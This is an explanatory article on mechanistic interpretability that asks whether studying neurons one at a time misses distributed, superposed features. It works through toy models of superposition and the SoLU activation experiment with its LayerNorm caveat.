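# Whether Neuron-Level Interpretability Misses Features Essential to Model Behaviour

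## Neurons, features and bases

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's internal parts to explain its outputs. Researchers began with single neurons and found many that matched recognisable concepts, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues recount in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). A neuron in an image model might respond to curves or dogs' heads. Describing every neuron this way would explain much of the network. Language models have proved harder to explain because many of their neurons respond to mixtures of things with no evident connection. A model can also spread a property of the text so thinly over hundreds of neurons that no single neuron shows it. Researchers disagree about how much of a model's behaviour depends on such properties, and the answer limits how much they can explain by studying neurons one at a time.

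### What an MLP layer computes

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token's vector separately. Both layers add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

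The MLP layer works in three steps. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of learned weights, which projects it up into a longer vector. It applies an activation function, a simple nonlinear function, to the longer vector, usually to each number separately. A second matrix then projects the result back down to the original length. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, writes a basic version as

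FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁) W₂

where x is the token's vector and W₁ and W₂ are the two matrices. The activation function here is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In the model that Shazeer trained, x has 768 numbers and the hidden vector between the two matrices has 3,072. Without an activation function in the middle, the two matrices would amount to a single one.

A neuron is one of those 3,072 hidden numbers, taken after the activation function. Each neuron's input weights form a template, and the better the token's vector matches it, the larger the number that enters the activation function. Its output weights form a vector, which the layer multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the residual stream. The layer's output is the sum of these scaled vectors over all its neurons.

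Many current models use a more complicated neuron. Shazeer tested several "gated" designs, among them SwiGLU, which major model families including PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen later adopted, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). A SwiGLU neuron has two templates instead of one. Matching the token's vector against them yields two numbers, a gate value g and an up value u, and the neuron's activation is

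Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ).

Swish is a smoothed ReLU. It is close to g when g is large and positive and close to zero when g is large and negative, but in between it dips to about −0.28. The extra template requires a third matrix, so Shazeer cut the hidden vector from 3,072 numbers to 2,048 to keep the parameter count and amount of computation the same. The SwiGLU model still predicted missing text better than the ReLU model, with an error (log-perplexity) of 1.636 against 1.677. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement.

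For interpreting neurons, the important change is that a SwiGLU activation can be negative, whereas a ReLU activation is either zero or positive. A SwiGLU neuron with g = 3 has an activation of about 5.7 when u = 2 and about −5.7 when u = −2. If both values are negative, the activation is positive again but can be small, such as about 0.5 for g = −1 and u = −2. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) examines a case where this matters, a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output weights point towards the word "again". In a sample of about 20 million tokens, the neuron had a positive gate value and a negative up value 67.7% of the time, so it mostly pushed against "again". *GLUScope* found no pattern in the text when both values were positive. Both were negative 17% of the time, and the strongest of those activations came where "again" was the right next word or a plausible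 one, as after "once". A tool that recorded only the neuron's largest activations would not have shown this pattern.

Low values can also matter to the model. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) reports that clamping only the negative inputs to the activation function, in only a few neurons per layer, made several families of language models significantly worse.

### Features and directions

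Researchers use "feature" for things like "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog", but they have not agreed on an exact definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat". It could be any property that people understand, but that would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model had learned and chemists did not know about. Or it could be a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They lean towards this third definition, though they concede that it is slightly circular. Because it ties features to neurons, it is poorly suited to asking what neurons miss. A looser definition suits that question better, in which a feature is a property of the input that the model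 represents and uses, whatever pattern of activity carries it.

Requiring that the model use the property excludes some properties that a researcher could detect. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses a toy code with one neuron for every pairing of a colour and a shape, such as red circle or blue square. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, could detect "red" in this code by adding up all the red neurons, but Olah thinks it wrong to say that the code has a "red" feature.

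Most work on the subject assumes that a model represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations. A direction is a combination of neuron activations in fixed proportions. When several features are present, their directions add up, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Elhage and colleagues defend this assumption partly by arguing that networks consist mostly of linear operations, so a later layer can pick out a direction in a single step. A feature is neuron-aligned if its direction consists almost entirely of one neuron, and distributed if it combines many.

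### Why the neuron axes are special

Writing a vector as a list of numbers requires a set of axes, called a basis. Rotating the axes changes the numbers, but the vector and the information in it stay the same. So it is fair to ask why the individual numbers should mean anything.

In principle, features in the residual stream have no reason to align with its coordinate axes. Every layer that reads from the stream or writes to it does so through a matrix, so one can rotate the stream and build the opposite rotation into those matrices without changing what the model computes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried this on a model with 200 million parameters in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They first replaced a normalising step that depends slightly on the choice of axes with one that does not, then applied a random rotation throughout. The loss, which is the average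 error of the model's next-token predictions, was about 3.02 before the rotation and changed by less than it does when one retrains the model from a different random start.

The hidden vector of an MLP layer does not allow this, because the activation function works on each coordinate separately. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result therefore depends on the choice of axes, and the network applies the function along the neuron axes. Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when something in the architecture or training encourages features to align with its axes. The neuron basis is privileged because each neuron has its own activation function, so features on separate neurons can vary independently, while features that share a neuron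 interfere with each other. Gurnee and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, therefore use the word "neuron" for these hidden coordinates and not for the residual stream.

It therefore matters where in the layer a researcher measures. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons between neurons and other units used the layer's output, after the projection back down. The coordinates of that vector are those of the residual stream, so a poor result for them is little evidence about neurons.

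The contrast between the two places is somewhat less clear in trained models than in theory. In the model that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah studied, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 residual-stream coordinates in a typical layer took extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the existing axes as special. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, uses a thought experiment to explain how Adam differs from plain gradient descent. If a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards, plain gradient descent produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. The models did not depend on these special axes to learn, however, since they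 learned just as well when Elhage, Lasenby and Olah scrambled the stream's axes during training.

A privileged basis gives features a reason to line up with neurons, and no guarantee that they will.

### Polysemantic neurons, distributed features and superposition

People use three terms for features that fail to line up with neurons, and often treat them as interchangeable. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. A feature is distributed if many neurons carry it together. A layer is in superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not quite perpendicular, which causes some interference. A researcher can establish polysemanticity by studying a single neuron, and distribution by studying a single feature. Gurnee and colleagues note that proving superposition requires finding more features than there are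 neurons.

A layer can have polysemantic neurons and distributed features without any superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, show this with two neurons and two features. Let the features be "French text" and "mentions a dog", and at first give each a neuron of its own. Then rotate both directions by 45 degrees:

- neuron A = 0.71 × French − 0.71 × dog
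- neuron B = 0.71 × French + 0.71 × dog

Both neurons now respond to both features, so someone looking at neuron B alone would be puzzled to find it active for both French passages and dogs. Yet the two feature directions are still perpendicular, so no information has been lost. A later layer that adds A and B and multiplies by 0.71 recovers the strength of "French" exactly, with no contribution from the dog feature. Two features fit in two dimensions without superposition. The researcher's only problem is the choice of axes, which a suitable rotation would fix. In real superposition, there are more features than axes, so no rotation can give every feature its own.

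Gurnee and colleagues also imagine the reverse case, superposition in which no feature is distributed. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and each responds to a different feature of Python code and a different feature of romance novels. The layer then represents 200 features, each on a single neuron. Since a text is hardly ever both Python code and a romance novel, the model can use the context, already held in the residual stream, to distinguish the two features on each neuron. They grant that if the context counts as part of a feature's pattern, the feature is distributed after all. The neurons are polysemantic, but a researcher who read enough text would find both meanings of every one.

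A feature can be distributed without making any neuron polysemantic. If ten neurons all responded only to French text, "French" would be distributed over ten neurons, each of them easy to interpret. "Distributed" also has another meaning in machine learning. Olah describes a code in which one neuron stands for "green" and another for "square", so that a green square activates both. The representation of the object is spread over two neurons, but each feature has its own neuron.

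Showing that many neurons are polysemantic, or even that a layer is in superposition, proves little about what neuron-level study misses. The serious problem for neuron-level study is a feature that the model needs but that can't be clearly detected in any single neuron.

### Essential and invisible features

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied SoLU, an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret. They suspected that their models had features not aligned with individual neurons that were "essential to the loss" but might be "invisible" to someone looking at the neurons.

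A feature is essential if removing it raises the model's loss or changes its behaviour. The loss is an average over a great deal of text, so a feature that determines what the model does in one sentence out of a million may hardly affect it. Removal, or ablation, usually means replacing an activation with zero or with its average over many texts. Arora and colleagues prefer the average in their main tests because the network may hardly ever produce a zero, and any damage might then come from the unusual input. To remove a distributed feature, the researcher has to remove the activity along the feature's whole direction. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by the evidence they require, and put the claim that a network uses a feature well above the claim that a probe can decode it, because only an intervention can establish use.

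A feature is invisible if inspecting neurons one at a time would not reveal it. Whether a feature counts as invisible therefore depends on how thoroughly the researcher inspects them. The common method is to collect the passages on which a neuron fires most strongly and look for a theme. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues warned that such passages show only whether a neuron has a single meaning when it fires strongly.

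A feature can be essential to a model's behaviour yet almost invisible in individual neurons. Suppose a model spreads a feature of strength 1 evenly over 1,000 neurons. The squares of the shares must add up to 1, so each neuron carries 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. A neuron that also has its own feature of strength 1 will show that feature about thirty times more strongly. But a later layer that reads the whole direction multiplies each of the 1,000 activations by a matching weight of about 0.03, which gives 0.001 per neuron, and adds the results to recover the feature's full strength of 1.

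Removing neurons one at a time would not reveal the feature either, because the later layer still receives 0.999 when any one of them is missing. Removing the whole direction reduces that input to zero.

However, other activity in the same neurons also affects the sum. If a hundred of them fire at strength 1 for unrelated reasons, they typically shift the sum by about 0.3 when the signs of their contributions are random, and by about 3 when the signs all agree. A thinly spread feature is therefore most useful to a model when few other neurons are strongly active or when their effects cancel.

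A researcher could correctly explain what makes each of the 1,000 neurons fire strongly, and none of the explanations would include this feature. If the model depends on the feature, the full set of explanations would still omit part of what the model does.

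## Theory: why features may not line up with neurons

Training may not give each feature its own neuron, even though each neuron's separate activation function might encourage this. The main reason is that a network can often lower its loss by storing more features than it has dimensions, provided the features are rare. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, with networks small enough to inspect completely. A rival account attributes some of the mixing of features within neurons to chance at the start of training.

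### The toy model

The toy model compresses a list of n features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct the list. If x is the vector of feature values, the hidden vector is h = Wx and the reconstruction is

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W is a matrix of learned weights, with one column per feature that gives the feature's direction in the hidden space. Wᵀ is its transpose, so the model reads each feature along the same direction in which it stored it. The bias b is a learned constant for each output. Each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, weighted by an "importance" that the researcher assigns to each feature.

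Because Elhage and colleagues had invented the features, they could read from the weights W how the model stored each one. In one experiment, the model had five dimensions in which to store 20 features of declining importance. A version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features, in perpendicular directions, and dropped the other 15. The ReLU version did the same when all the features were always present. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five, in overlapping directions. The less important features overlapped first, and eventually even the most important ones did.

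### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows why rarity matters. A model has one hidden dimension in which to store two equally important features, x₁ and x₂. The features occur independently, each with probability p, and when a feature is present, its value is uniform between 0 and 1.

The model can give the whole dimension to x₁ and reconstruct that feature perfectly. It then has no information about x₂, so its best constant output for x₂ is the average value, p/2. The expected squared error is the variance of x₂, p/3 − p²/4.

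Alternatively, it can store the features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and reconstruct x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is absent, h is 0.8 and the reconstructions are 0.8 and 0, which are correct. They are also correct when only x₂ is present. Errors arise only when both features are present. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, h is 0.3 and the reconstructions are 0.3 and 0, each wrong by 0.5. In general, each reconstruction is wrong by the smaller of the two values, and the square of this error averages 1/6 when both features are present. That happens with probability p², so the expected loss is p² × 2 × 1/6, or p²/3.

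Storing both features is therefore better when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, that is, when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.05, the loss is about 0.0008 if both features are stored and 0.016 if one is dropped, which is about 19 times as large. The advantage of storing both grows as the features become rarer, because dropping a feature adds loss every time it appears, while sharing adds loss only when both appear at once.

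The ReLU on the output is essential to this. Shi and colleagues show, for a similar pair of on-or-off features, that a linear readout of the shared dimension can recover at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The same limit applies here. Two half-recovered features have a total error of p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping one of them.

In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the loss exactly for a version without biases and found another solution besides these two. When both features are common and important, the model can minimise its loss by giving them almost the same weight, about 0.71, and confusing them with each other.

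### Which features share

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat a layer's dimensions as a limited resource to be divided among features. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it receives, from 0 to 1, and ask which allocation gives the lowest loss. In their model, which uses a squaring activation function, the most important features each receive a full dimension, moderately important features share dimensions, and the least important receive no capacity.

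Sharing a dimension also requires the features' kurtosis to be above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, extreme values, and it is 3 for the normal distribution. Above 3, a feature benefits more from the first part of a dimension than from the last, so splitting a dimension between features can be better than giving it all to one. At 3 or below, the best allocation gives each feature either a full dimension or none. A feature that is present with probability p and then uniform between −1 and 1 has a kurtosis of 1.8/p, so sharing becomes possible when p is below 0.6, close to the 4/7 of the two-feature example. At p = 0.05, the kurtosis is 36, and features share dimensions if their importance is between about 6% and 100% of the level at which they would get a full dimension.

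The potential gain from letting feature directions overlap is large when features are very rare. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds for a toy model with d hidden dimensions and an output function such as t³, where each feature is present with probability p. Without overlap, the model can reduce the loss by an amount proportional to p × d. With overlap, the best reduction is proportional to p × d³ if each feature is present in fewer than about one in d³ inputs. Up to constant factors, a layer would need d³ dimensions to achieve this reduction without overlap. The result applies only when there are more than d³ features to store.

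The arrangement of features also depends on which ones occur together. In Elhage and colleagues' models, features that often appeared together tended to get perpendicular directions, while features that never did tended to get overlapping ones. However, overlap between related features can be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a ReLU autoencoder trained on the words in passages of text, in which the directions for the twelve months formed a circle. If passages that mention June often mention July too, some interference between the two improves the reconstruction.

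### Adding an activation function to the hidden layer

The hidden vector in the toy model has no activation function, so its axes are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. Rotating W leaves WᵀW, and therefore every output, unchanged. The model shows that features can outnumber dimensions, but it doesn't show whether they line up with neurons.

Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained models with a ReLU on the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx). The ReLU prevents two features from sharing a neuron by pointing in opposite directions, because a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is zero whenever x₂ is larger. For each level of rarity, they trained 1,000 models with ten features and five neurons and examined the one with the lowest loss. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several, and some models contained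 both kinds of neuron. Even then, a feature typically belonged to a definite set of neurons.

A weakness of this experiment is that a model can copy a list of numbers without a hidden activation function, and these models bypassed it where possible. Hidden biases, for instance, became positive in training, which kept the neurons in the range where ReLU changes nothing. Elhage and colleagues then chose a task that does need the activation function, computing the absolute value of each feature. Two neurons can do this for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With 100 features and 40 neurons, each neuron again represented a single feature when features were common, and features shared neurons when they were rare. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come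 from its main feature, while its weaker activations come from a wider mix of features.

A feature with a small input weight can still matter to the output. Elhage and colleagues found neurons with patterns such as input weights of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B.

- When A is 1 and B is absent, the activation is 2, which contributes 2 × ½ = 1 to the output for A.
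- When B is −1 and A is absent, the activation is only ½, which contributes ½ × 2 = 1 to the output for B.

Both contributions are correct, although the neuron fires four times as strongly for A as for B. But A also adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the output for B, so a second neuron has to suppress that output when A is present. A researcher who looked only at the first neuron's strongest activations would label it an A neuron and miss its part in computing |B|.

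An activation function in the hidden layer thus tends to align features with individual neurons, but this tendency is weak for rare features because they seldom occur together, so sharing a neuron causes little interference.

### Computing with shared neurons

An MLP layer can also compute new features from old ones without giving any new feature its own neuron. Shi and colleagues describe a design by Hänni and colleagues (2024) for detecting every pair of features that are present together. Each neuron receives input from a random selection of features and fires only if at least two of them are present. To detect features A and B together, a later layer averages all the neurons that receive input from both. Any of these neurons may also fire for other pairs, so no single neuron represents "A and B", but their average does. The design shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training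 would find them. Its guarantee also applies only to enormous layers. For a million features, the width formula gives about 25 billion neurons, before constant factors.

Networks that learn to compute this way have been hard to produce. One network with 50 hidden ReLU neurons seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 features. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its apparent success to noise that the architecture mixed into the training targets. When trained without this noise, the network did no better on rare features than one that computes 50 of them perfectly and ignores the rest.

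In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the source of the noise and changed the loss instead. With the usual squared error, their network computed half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well, though it consistently underestimated their values. It used five to seven neurons for each feature, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. To test whether the set of active neurons identifies the feature, they placed one feature's activations on another feature's neurons. In every pair they tried, the network's strongest output was then the second feature.

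The same layer with the same activation function can therefore learn either neuron-aligned or distributed features, depending on how training penalises errors. Squared error does not always lead to alignment. Elhage and colleagues also used it, and features still shared neurons in their absolute-value networks. This may be because those networks had a ReLU and a bias on the output, which can remove small amounts of interference, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's output layer was linear. Language models usually train on neither loss, so it is unclear which of these networks they resemble more.

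### Comparing activation functions

*The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* compares six replacements for the ReLU in the original toy model. GELU and SiLU (also called Swish) are smoothed versions of ReLU. Sigmoid maps any number to between 0 and 1, and Tanh to between −1 and 1. SoLU multiplies each number by a factor that increases with how far the number exceeds the others in the layer.

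| Function | What the models did |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Kept the most important features separate when features were common; overlapped nearly all of them when features were rare, often in opposite pairs |
| GELU, SiLU | Overlapped fewer features than ReLU, generally two at most per hidden coordinate, with one dominant |
| Sigmoid | Overlapped features throughout the layer as soon as they were sometimes absent |
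| Tanh | Kept only the most important features, with almost no overlap |
| SoLU | Overlapped all features, whether common or rare |

In another test with 200 features and 20 dimensions, Sigmoid and SoLU reached "nearly 20 features per dimension" by the measure used. This cannot be a literal count, because the test had only ten features per dimension.

These results are weak evidence about MLP neurons because the activation functions were applied only to the output. Some of the differences also reflect how well each function suited the task. The targets were all between 0 and 1, so half of Tanh's range was useless. SoLU favours a few large values, so it reproduces a list of independent numbers poorly. Its designers meant it for the hidden layer, where the same tendency might help align features with separate neurons. Still, the choice of function does seem to matter. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood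 Research, who replicated several of Elhage and colleagues' experiments, also found that some functions led to more polysemanticity than others.

### Polysemantic neurons by accident

Features can also come to share a neuron by chance, even when there are neurons to spare. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. An earlier report on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how it happens in a toy model much like the original one, but with an L1 penalty, which adds the total size of the hidden activations to the loss. The penalty shrinks all of a feature's weights at the same rate, while the benefit of representing the feature increases each weight in proportion to its size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until the feature is usually represented by whichever neuron started with the largest weight for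 it.

With m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting out strongest on the same neuron. In half of those cases their weights have opposite signs. The ReLU on the output can then keep the features distinct, so training does not move them to different neurons. For n features, this predicts about n²/4m shared neurons. With 256 features, a layer of 256 neurons would have about 64 shared neurons, and a layer of 4,096 would have about four. Experiments over this range roughly matched the formula. Adding neurons is therefore an inefficient remedy, because the sharing only disappears when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features.

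This kind of sharing is a less serious problem for neuron-level study than superposition, because each feature is still represented by a single neuron. A researcher could find both features by examining the neuron's positive and negative activations.

The result depends on some artificial conditions. Only one feature was present at a time in the training data. A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted that the effect would shrink greatly, perhaps to nothing, if features often appeared together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely appear together, but agreed that this needed testing. The result also relied on an L1 penalty, which is uncommon in practice, although Lecomte and colleagues later found that noise can also cause features to share neurons by accident.

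If random initialisation can produce polysemantic neurons, a different initialisation might prevent them. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that initialising neurons with negative biases steered toy models towards one feature per neuron. The resulting model separated its features about as well as the best model trained with an L1 penalty, and had a comparable loss. So the presence of polysemantic neurons in a network does not prove that they were necessary for its performance.

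### From toy models to language models

The case for packing is strongest when features are very rare, as many in language are. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about people who are probably mentioned less than once in a million tokens. In the two-feature example, when p is one in a million, storing both features gives a loss about a million times smaller than dropping one.

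Theory thus shows that a network can lower its loss by distributing features over neurons, but not how much a given language model does so. Researchers have found evidence of superposition in language models, but they do not know how much of the mixing of features within neurons it explains. A survey by Shi and colleagues, published in September 2026, lists three candidate causes of polysemantic neurons: a shortage of dimensions, features rotated away from the neuron axes, and redundancy caused by noise in training. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

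## The SoLU experiment: a changed activation function and the features it may hide

If a model lowers its loss by letting features share neurons, an activation function that discourages sharing should make neurons easier to interpret and predictions worse. Elhage and colleagues saw both effects in *Softmax Linear Units*, their 2022 study at the AI company Anthropic. They had made little progress in understanding MLP layers, especially the first one in any model, so they looked for an architecture whose neurons people could interpret. The one they found predicted text poorly until they added a second operation. They came to suspect that this operation worked by letting the model use distributed features again, in a form that was harder to detect.

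### How SoLU favours single neurons

The baseline models used the activation function GELU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid turns a number into a fraction between 0 and 1, so GELU multiplies each hidden value by a fraction that depends on that value alone. SoLU, short for softmax linear unit, uses softmax instead:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)).

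Here x is the vector of the layer's n hidden values before the activation function. The softmax fractions add up to 1, so a larger fraction for one neuron leaves less for the others. Because of the exponential, a neuron whose value is 1 higher than another's gets a fraction about 2.7 times as large, and one whose value is 4 higher gets a fraction about 55 times as large.

In a layer of four neurons, SoLU turns the vector (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.79, 0, 0, 0), which is 95% of the original length. The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) is just as long, but SoLU multiplies each value by a quarter, and the result, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), is only 25% of the original length. A model therefore gets a much stronger output from a feature if it puts the feature on one neuron rather than spreading it across several.

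In a layer of realistic size, an input must be larger to keep much of its value. In a layer of 3,072 neurons where all the others are at zero, an input of 4 keeps less than 2% of its value, and an input of about 8 keeps half. Elhage and colleagues split each layer of their larger models across several processors and computed the softmax separately on each part. In informal tests, this made little difference to performance or interpretability.

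### The cost in performance

SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ones 30–50% smaller, and performance fell more in the larger models. Elhage and colleagues point out that the superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss.

They then added a LayerNorm between the SoLU and the matrix that projects the hidden vector back down, to correct the size of the activations and make training easier. LayerNorm, which transformers already use elsewhere, subtracts the average of a vector's numbers from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate.

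Adding the LayerNorm removed almost all of the performance penalty. Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of SoLU and baseline models with one to 64 layers and about 10 million to 50 billion parameters. For each SoLU model, they calculated an effective size, the size of the baseline model that would reach the same loss. The effective size was always between 0.95 and 1.05 times the actual size, and it was 1.01 times for the largest model. These differences mostly corresponded to about 0.01 nats of loss, out of a total between 1.6 and 3. The paired models also did about equally well on seven sets of test questions, although the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia.

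The training settings came from earlier work on the baseline, so they should have favoured the baseline if anything. But the baseline had no extra LayerNorm, and LayerNorm can improve GELU models too. SoLU may therefore still reduce performance in a way that this comparison does not show.

### How LayerNorm can restore a spread feature

A small example shows why the LayerNorm complicates the interpretation of neurons. The last column leaves out the learned scale and shift.

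| Hidden values | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

In the second row, the average after SoLU is about 0.18. Subtracting it leaves two values of 0.18 and two of −0.18. Their standard deviation is also 0.18, so dividing by it gives 1 and −1.

After SoLU, the vector in the first row is about seven times as long as the one in the second, but after LayerNorm both have length 2, so the next matrix receives the two patterns at equal strength. A researcher who looked at the SoLU activations would see one strong neuron in the first case and two faint ones in the second, and might well ignore the faint ones.

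The recovery fails when a strong neuron is active on the same token. Suppose a feature is spread over neurons 2 and 3. When it occurs alone, the hidden values are (0, 1, 1, 0), and after LayerNorm neuron 2 is 2 units higher than neuron 4. If neuron 1 has a value of 4, the hidden values are (4, 1, 1, 0), and the gap between neurons 2 and 4 shrinks to about 0.03, so the next matrix receives almost nothing of the spread feature.

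Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that a SoLU model may have two tiers of features. Neuron-aligned features dominate the activations whenever they are present. Other features have a large effect only on tokens where no neuron-aligned features are present and LayerNorm enlarges the activations that SoLU shrank.

### One model, two sets of activations

LayerNorm also makes the denominator of the softmax irrelevant to the model's output. Let S be the sum of all the exponentials. Each SoLU activation is xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / S, and S is the same for every neuron in the layer. Dividing a whole vector by S also divides its average and its standard deviation by S, so S cancels when LayerNorm subtracts the one and divides by the other:

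LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / S) = LN(x · exp(x)).

LayerNorm includes a small constant to prevent division by zero, so the equality is only approximate when all the activations are tiny. Otherwise, a model with SoLU and LayerNorm computes the same thing as one with x · exp(x) and LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues remark that, numerical precision aside, one could train the exponential version and switch to SoLU afterwards.

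The two versions differ in the activations that a researcher sees before the LayerNorm. On any one token, the proportions between neurons are the same, but S varies from token to token, and this can change which passages seem to activate a neuron most. Suppose the hidden values are (3, 0, 0, 0) on token P and (4, 8, 0, 0) on token Q. The first neuron then has these values:

| Where the researcher measures | Token P | Token Q |
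|---|---|---|
| After SoLU | 2.61 | 0.07 |
| After x · exp(x) | 60.3 | 218.4 |
| After LayerNorm, in either version | 1.73 | −0.56 |

The passages with the highest SoLU activations would include P but not Q, while Q would rank first in the exponential version, even though the two models make identical predictions. A researcher's findings therefore depend partly on how they write the model down and which part of it they examine.

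Elhage and colleagues interpreted the SoLU activations before the LayerNorm. The values after it arguably better describe what the model uses, because they are the input to the next matrix.

### The blinded test of neurons

To measure whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, three of the researchers judged 660 neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages on which it fired strongly. Each passage was a few paragraphs long, with the activations highlighted. They marked the neuron as interpretable if, in one to two minutes, they found a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or phrases about music, that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

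The judges rated 60 neurons from the baseline and 60 from the SoLU model at each of five sizes. In models with up to 40 layers, they marked about 35% of baseline neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable. With 240 neurons on each side, a gap of 25 percentage points is far too large to explain by chance. At 64 layers the figures were 33% and 42%, a gap about as large as its standard error, so the test is weak evidence that SoLU helped in the largest model.

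Elhage and colleagues did not know why the benefit shrank. Neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise, and the researchers had the impression that the 64-layer model had such neurons. Training may also work differently in very deep models.

The remaining 60 neurons came from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. This model scored about halfway between the other two. With 60 neurons, the percentage has a standard error of about six points, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that part of the improvement came from the LayerNorm.

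The judges also differed in strictness. One marked about 20% of baseline neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable, while the other two gave figures closer to 40% and 60%, respectively. Later discussion revealed that the stricter judge had been less willing to ignore small activations. This is consistent with SoLU making off-topic activations smaller, but it does not show that those activations had become unimportant to the model.

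The interpretations of some neurons passed a stricter test than a quick look at passages. In a one-layer model, a neuron in the MLP layer can affect the output only directly, so its output weights show which next tokens it makes more likely. One neuron in the one-layer SoLU model seemed to fire on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Consistent with this, its weights raised the probability of mixed-case fragments that rarely occur in words and lowered the probability of English words.

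In larger models, Elhage and colleagues found separate neurons in the early layers for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A neuron in a middle layer fired on numbers only when they counted people. Another in the last layer fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely as the next token, as in "stragglers". They could not find most such neurons before using SoLU models, though they were not very confident in each individual interpretation.

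*Neuron to Graph* (2023), which describes an algorithm for interpreting neurons automatically, calls SoLU models an ideal test case because more of their neurons represent a single feature.

Elhage and colleagues used their measure in the hope that a neuron with one meaning when it fired strongly would usually have one meaning in general. In a note they added after publication, they reported that further experiments had made them less optimistic about this, at least where researchers try to make strong activations cleaner. They concluded that the measure was probably a poor guide for choosing between architectures.

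The SoLU experiment illustrates how a test of individual neurons could miss features. SoLU reduces weak activations when stronger ones are present, and the test looked only at strong activations. A high score could therefore mean either that each neuron represented one feature, or that its other features had moved to activations too weak to appear among the top passages. The judges also saw few examples where a neuron did not fire, so they might not have noticed if it responded to only some cases of the pattern they had in mind.

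### Neurons before and after LayerNorm

To look for hidden features, Elhage and colleagues collected passages at many levels of activation, both before and after the LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, they had a strong impression that many more passages failed to fit the neuron's apparent meaning after the LayerNorm than before it. The difference was largest among weak activations.

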